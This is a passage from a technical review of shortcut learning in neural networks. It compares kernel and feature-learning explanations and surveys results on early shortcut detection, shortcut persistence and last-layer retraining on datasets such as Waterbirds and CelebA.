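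A fixed linear kernel with squared error gives the same factor. If the shortcut is much larger in the input than the core feature, the slow mode's eigenvalue is about $1-r^2$ times the core feature's own eigenvalue. Here $r=1-2\pi$ is the correlation, so $1-r^2=4\pi(1-\pi)$. In the two-feature example, this approximation gives 0.36, close to the exact eigenvalue of 0.34. So the kernel account predicts both the delay and how it depends on the correlation, at least under the idealized assumption that the network learns the shortcut completely before it starts on the core feature.

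The size of the initial advantage also fits what feature-learning networks did on separate targets. For parities of degree $s$ (shortcut) and $c$ (core) in $n$ dimensions, the formulas of Qiu and colleagues imply that the ratio of initial gradients is about

$$(1-2\pi)\,n^{(c-s)/2}.$$

The kernel's eigenvalues for the two features differ by a factor of about $n^{c-s}$. Apart from the effect of the correlation, the gradients differ by the square root of that factor, or about $n^{(c-s)/2}$. In the main parity experiment, the shortcut had degree 4 and the core feature degree 10, so the gradients differ by about $n^3$ and the eigenvalues by about $n^6$. The formula also shows how predictivity and availability trade off, since a shortcut with a lower degree gets the larger initial gradient unless its correlation with the label is very weak.

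### Can one identify the shortcut early in training?

If a network first learns only the shortcut, its early mistakes should reveal the conflicting examples. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, proved a version of this for two-layer networks trained on squared error. Each input is the sum of a core vector $v_c$, a shortcut vector $v_s$ and noise. For two balanced classes, the early contributions of the two vectors to the output are proportional to

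$$\text{core: }\tfrac12\|v_c\|^2\,t,\qquad \text{shortcut: }\left(\tfrac12-\pi\right)\|v_s\|^2\,t.$$

With 5% conflicting examples, the shortcut contributes more once $\|v_s\|^2$ is about 1.11 times $\|v_c\|^2$. When the shortcut's contribution is large enough relative to the noise, the outputs for agreeing and conflicting examples of the same class differ clearly.

The proof relies on a wide network behaving almost like a linear model of its inputs at the start of training, so the theorem confirms the kernel account's first prediction in a period when the network has hardly begun to learn features. In an experiment with the small convolutional network LeNet-5 on a version of Colored-MNIST, colour determined the output almost entirely during the first two passes through the data, and the groups were easy to separate. Yang and colleagues use this in their method SPARE, which clusters the early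 outputs and then samples the smaller clusters more often.

Some evidence also links the leading modes to recognizable shortcuts in images. Lim and colleagues split the output of a two-layer convolutional ReLU network into contributions from separate modes and mapped the pixels that mattered most to each. The modes with large eigenvalues concentrated on the patch in Patched-MNIST, the background in Waterbirds, and the edges of the face or the background, rather than the hair, in CelebA. These maps are qualitative and cover a few example images.

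Early separation fails when the network learns both features at once. Qiu and colleagues found this with staircases of degree 7 for the shortcut and 14 for the core feature. The result is consistent with the kernel account, because both staircases have low-degree parts and therefore components in the leading modes. But it undermines methods that use an early model to find examples where the two features conflict. On parities, these methods found most of the conflicting examples. On staircases and a harder image dataset, the examples shared by the selected set and the true set always made up less than half of the two sets combined, and sampling the selected examples more often did not improve worst-group accuracy.

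### Do networks forget the shortcut?

Qiu and colleagues tested whether the shortcut stayed in the hidden layer by training a new output layer to predict it. When the shortcut agreed with the label 90% of the time, a new output layer could still predict it long after the network had learned the core feature, and regularization did not change this. At about 60% agreement, the shortcut faded from the hidden layer during training. Separate groups of units carried the shortcut and the core feature, as in LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations.

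Their explanation treats the output as the sum of a core part with margin $m_c$ and a shortcut part that adds $m_s$ on agreeing examples and subtracts it on conflicting ones. For a given $m_c$, the best $m_s$ under cross-entropy satisfies

$$(1-\pi)\,h(m_c+m_s)=\pi\,h(m_c-m_s).$$

As $m_c$ grows without limit, the best $m_s$ falls to half its initial value, not to zero as Qiu and colleagues state. This is because $h(m)$ is close to $e^{-m}$ for large margins, so the condition becomes $m_s=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$. With 90% agreement the best $m_s$ falls from 2.2 to 1.1, and with 60% agreement from 0.41 to 0.20. Qiu and colleagues attribute the remaining shortcut to finite training time, but this nonzero limit makes its persistence less surprising than they suggest. The limit also fits their finding that weakly correlated shortcuts fade.

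A fixed kernel trained on cross-entropy behaves the same way. In the two-feature example, the shortcut's weight approached $\ln3\approx1.10$, the same value given here, while the core feature's weight kept growing. A shortcut that remains in the network is therefore consistent with the kernel account, and it may cause few errors if the core feature's margin is much larger.

In *Bias in Motion*, Jain and colleagues describe the forgetting of previously learned features, but their theory concerns the linear model discussed earlier, where a fixed kernel already explains the shortcut's decline. That model has no hidden layer in which the shortcut could remain, so the theory isn't a counterexample, though it looks like one.

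Jain and colleagues' experiments with networks don't settle the matter either. On CelebA, they trained only a new layer on top of a pretrained ResNet-18. The group with the higher accuracy changed during training for some pairs of attributes, with gaps of a few percentage points, but not for several others. Since the pretrained features stayed frozen, the network could not have forgotten them. On synthetic clusters, they trained all the weights of ReLU networks with two to five layers and saw the favoured group change twice. Such a change shows that the network's output has changed, but not whether its hidden units still encode the earlier feature.

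### Features that are present but underused

The same distinction applies to core features, since a network may recognize the bird and still classify mostly by the background. To test this, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, replaced a trained network's output layer with one fitted on held-out data with equal-sized groups. They kept the rest of the network fixed.

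The experiments used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet for the image datasets and the language model BERT for two text datasets. The MultiNLI task is to decide how two sentences relate, and words such as "never" are a shortcut for "contradiction". The CivilComments task is to recognize toxic comments, and mentions of groups such as women or Muslims are the shortcut. The table gives accuracy in percent.

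| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

A new output layer can only reweight the features in the last hidden layer, so the core features must already have been there. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, then asked whether training designed to protect the worst group produces better features. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with a method that minimizes the worst group's loss. After they refitted each network's output layer, the accuracies were 91.1% and 90.0%, so the specialized training had mainly improved how the output layer weighted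 the features.

Qiu and colleagues traced the gain to the output weights. Retraining greatly reduced the weights on shortcut units relative to those on core units. The shortcut remains in the hidden layer. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) points out that retraining only the final layer does not make the shortcut harder to decode.

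Networks trained on data with a shortcut do not always learn the core feature well enough for a new output layer to use it. Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-20 networks from scratch on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half (the shortcut) and an object that was harder to classify in the bottom half (the core feature). When the shortcut agreed with the label on 95% or 99% of the images, a new output layer could use the core feature almost as well as a network trained on that feature alone. When the agreement was perfect, a new output layer still worked well for telling 7s from 9s or coats from dresses, but not for telling cars from trucks.

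In the theory of *Freeze then Train* (2022), the core feature is learned only if its noise is much smaller than the shortcut's. Similarly, Yang and colleagues conclude that, at the end of the nearly linear phase, the core feature contributes little to the output on agreeing examples if the shortcut has much less noise relative to its size than the core feature does. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied last-layer retraining to medical data and found that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but remains susceptible to shortcuts.

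### What a fixed kernel can and cannot explain here

Some of this evidence is compatible with a fixed kernel. Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds in which every training image had the matching background. The network's worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey.

A linear model can show the same contrast. In the two-feature example, training on data without conflicts gives the solution $0.9z+0.1y$. This solution is wrong on every conflicting example but always right when the shortcut is absent, because the output then depends only on the small core term, $0.1y$. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the output for a Waterbirds image was close to the sum of the outputs for its bird and its background, as in a linear model of two features. ImageNet pretraining may already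 have supplied the features for recognizing birds, so fine-tuning might only have had to weight them.

A fixed kernel cannot explain how training on biased data could create a core feature in the hidden layer. In the kernel regime, training changes only the weights placed on the fixed gradients $g(x)$, so it cannot change whether a core feature is available, whatever the training labels are. Discarding the output layer of such a network would discard nearly everything useful it had learned, so refitting that layer would work about as well on an untrained network with the same initial weights.

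This test separates the two regimes, provided the network starts from random weights. The networks in the experiments with handwritten digits did, and Kirichenko and colleagues report a baseline check confirming that the trained network's representation of the core feature was not trivial. The separate groups of units in the Boolean experiments also suggest that the network learned features, since the weights on the core coordinates grew during training. A fixed kernel may therefore describe how a network weights its features without describing how those features arose.

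### Comparisons between the regimes

Direct comparisons of shortcut reliance in lazy and rich training are scarce. On CelebA and Waterbirds, George and colleagues found that ordinary training relied more on the shortcut than lazy training at first, but the difference later disappeared. They also solved a small model with a shortcut, a weaker core feature and a separate noise direction for each example. In that model, rich training favoured the shortcut more strongly early on, but both kinds of training converge to the same solution.

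Results on tasks without a conventional shortcut suggest that feature learning can sometimes reduce reliance on superficial patterns. In Tong and Pehlevan's matching task, lazy networks relied on statistical differences between "same" and "different" pairs, while rich networks learned to compare the items in each pair. But those differences never conflicted with the label, so the experiment doesn't show whether rich networks would still rely on the comparison if they did.

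*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) links large learning rates to less reliance on shortcuts. Large rates can move a network away from the kernel regime, but they also add noise to training and change which solutions are stable, so this result does not isolate the effect of feature learning.

The size of the model and its pretraining may matter more than whether fine-tuning is lazy or rich. Izmailov and colleagues found that the choice of pretraining strongly affected how well a new output layer could recover the core feature, while strong regularization helped little on most datasets. With a pretrained ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, ordinary training followed by fitting a new output layer gave a worst-group accuracy of 97% on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA. These models are small by current standards.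 None of the runs compared lazy with rich fine-tuning, so we cannot tell from them how much of the improvement came from features learned during fine-tuning.
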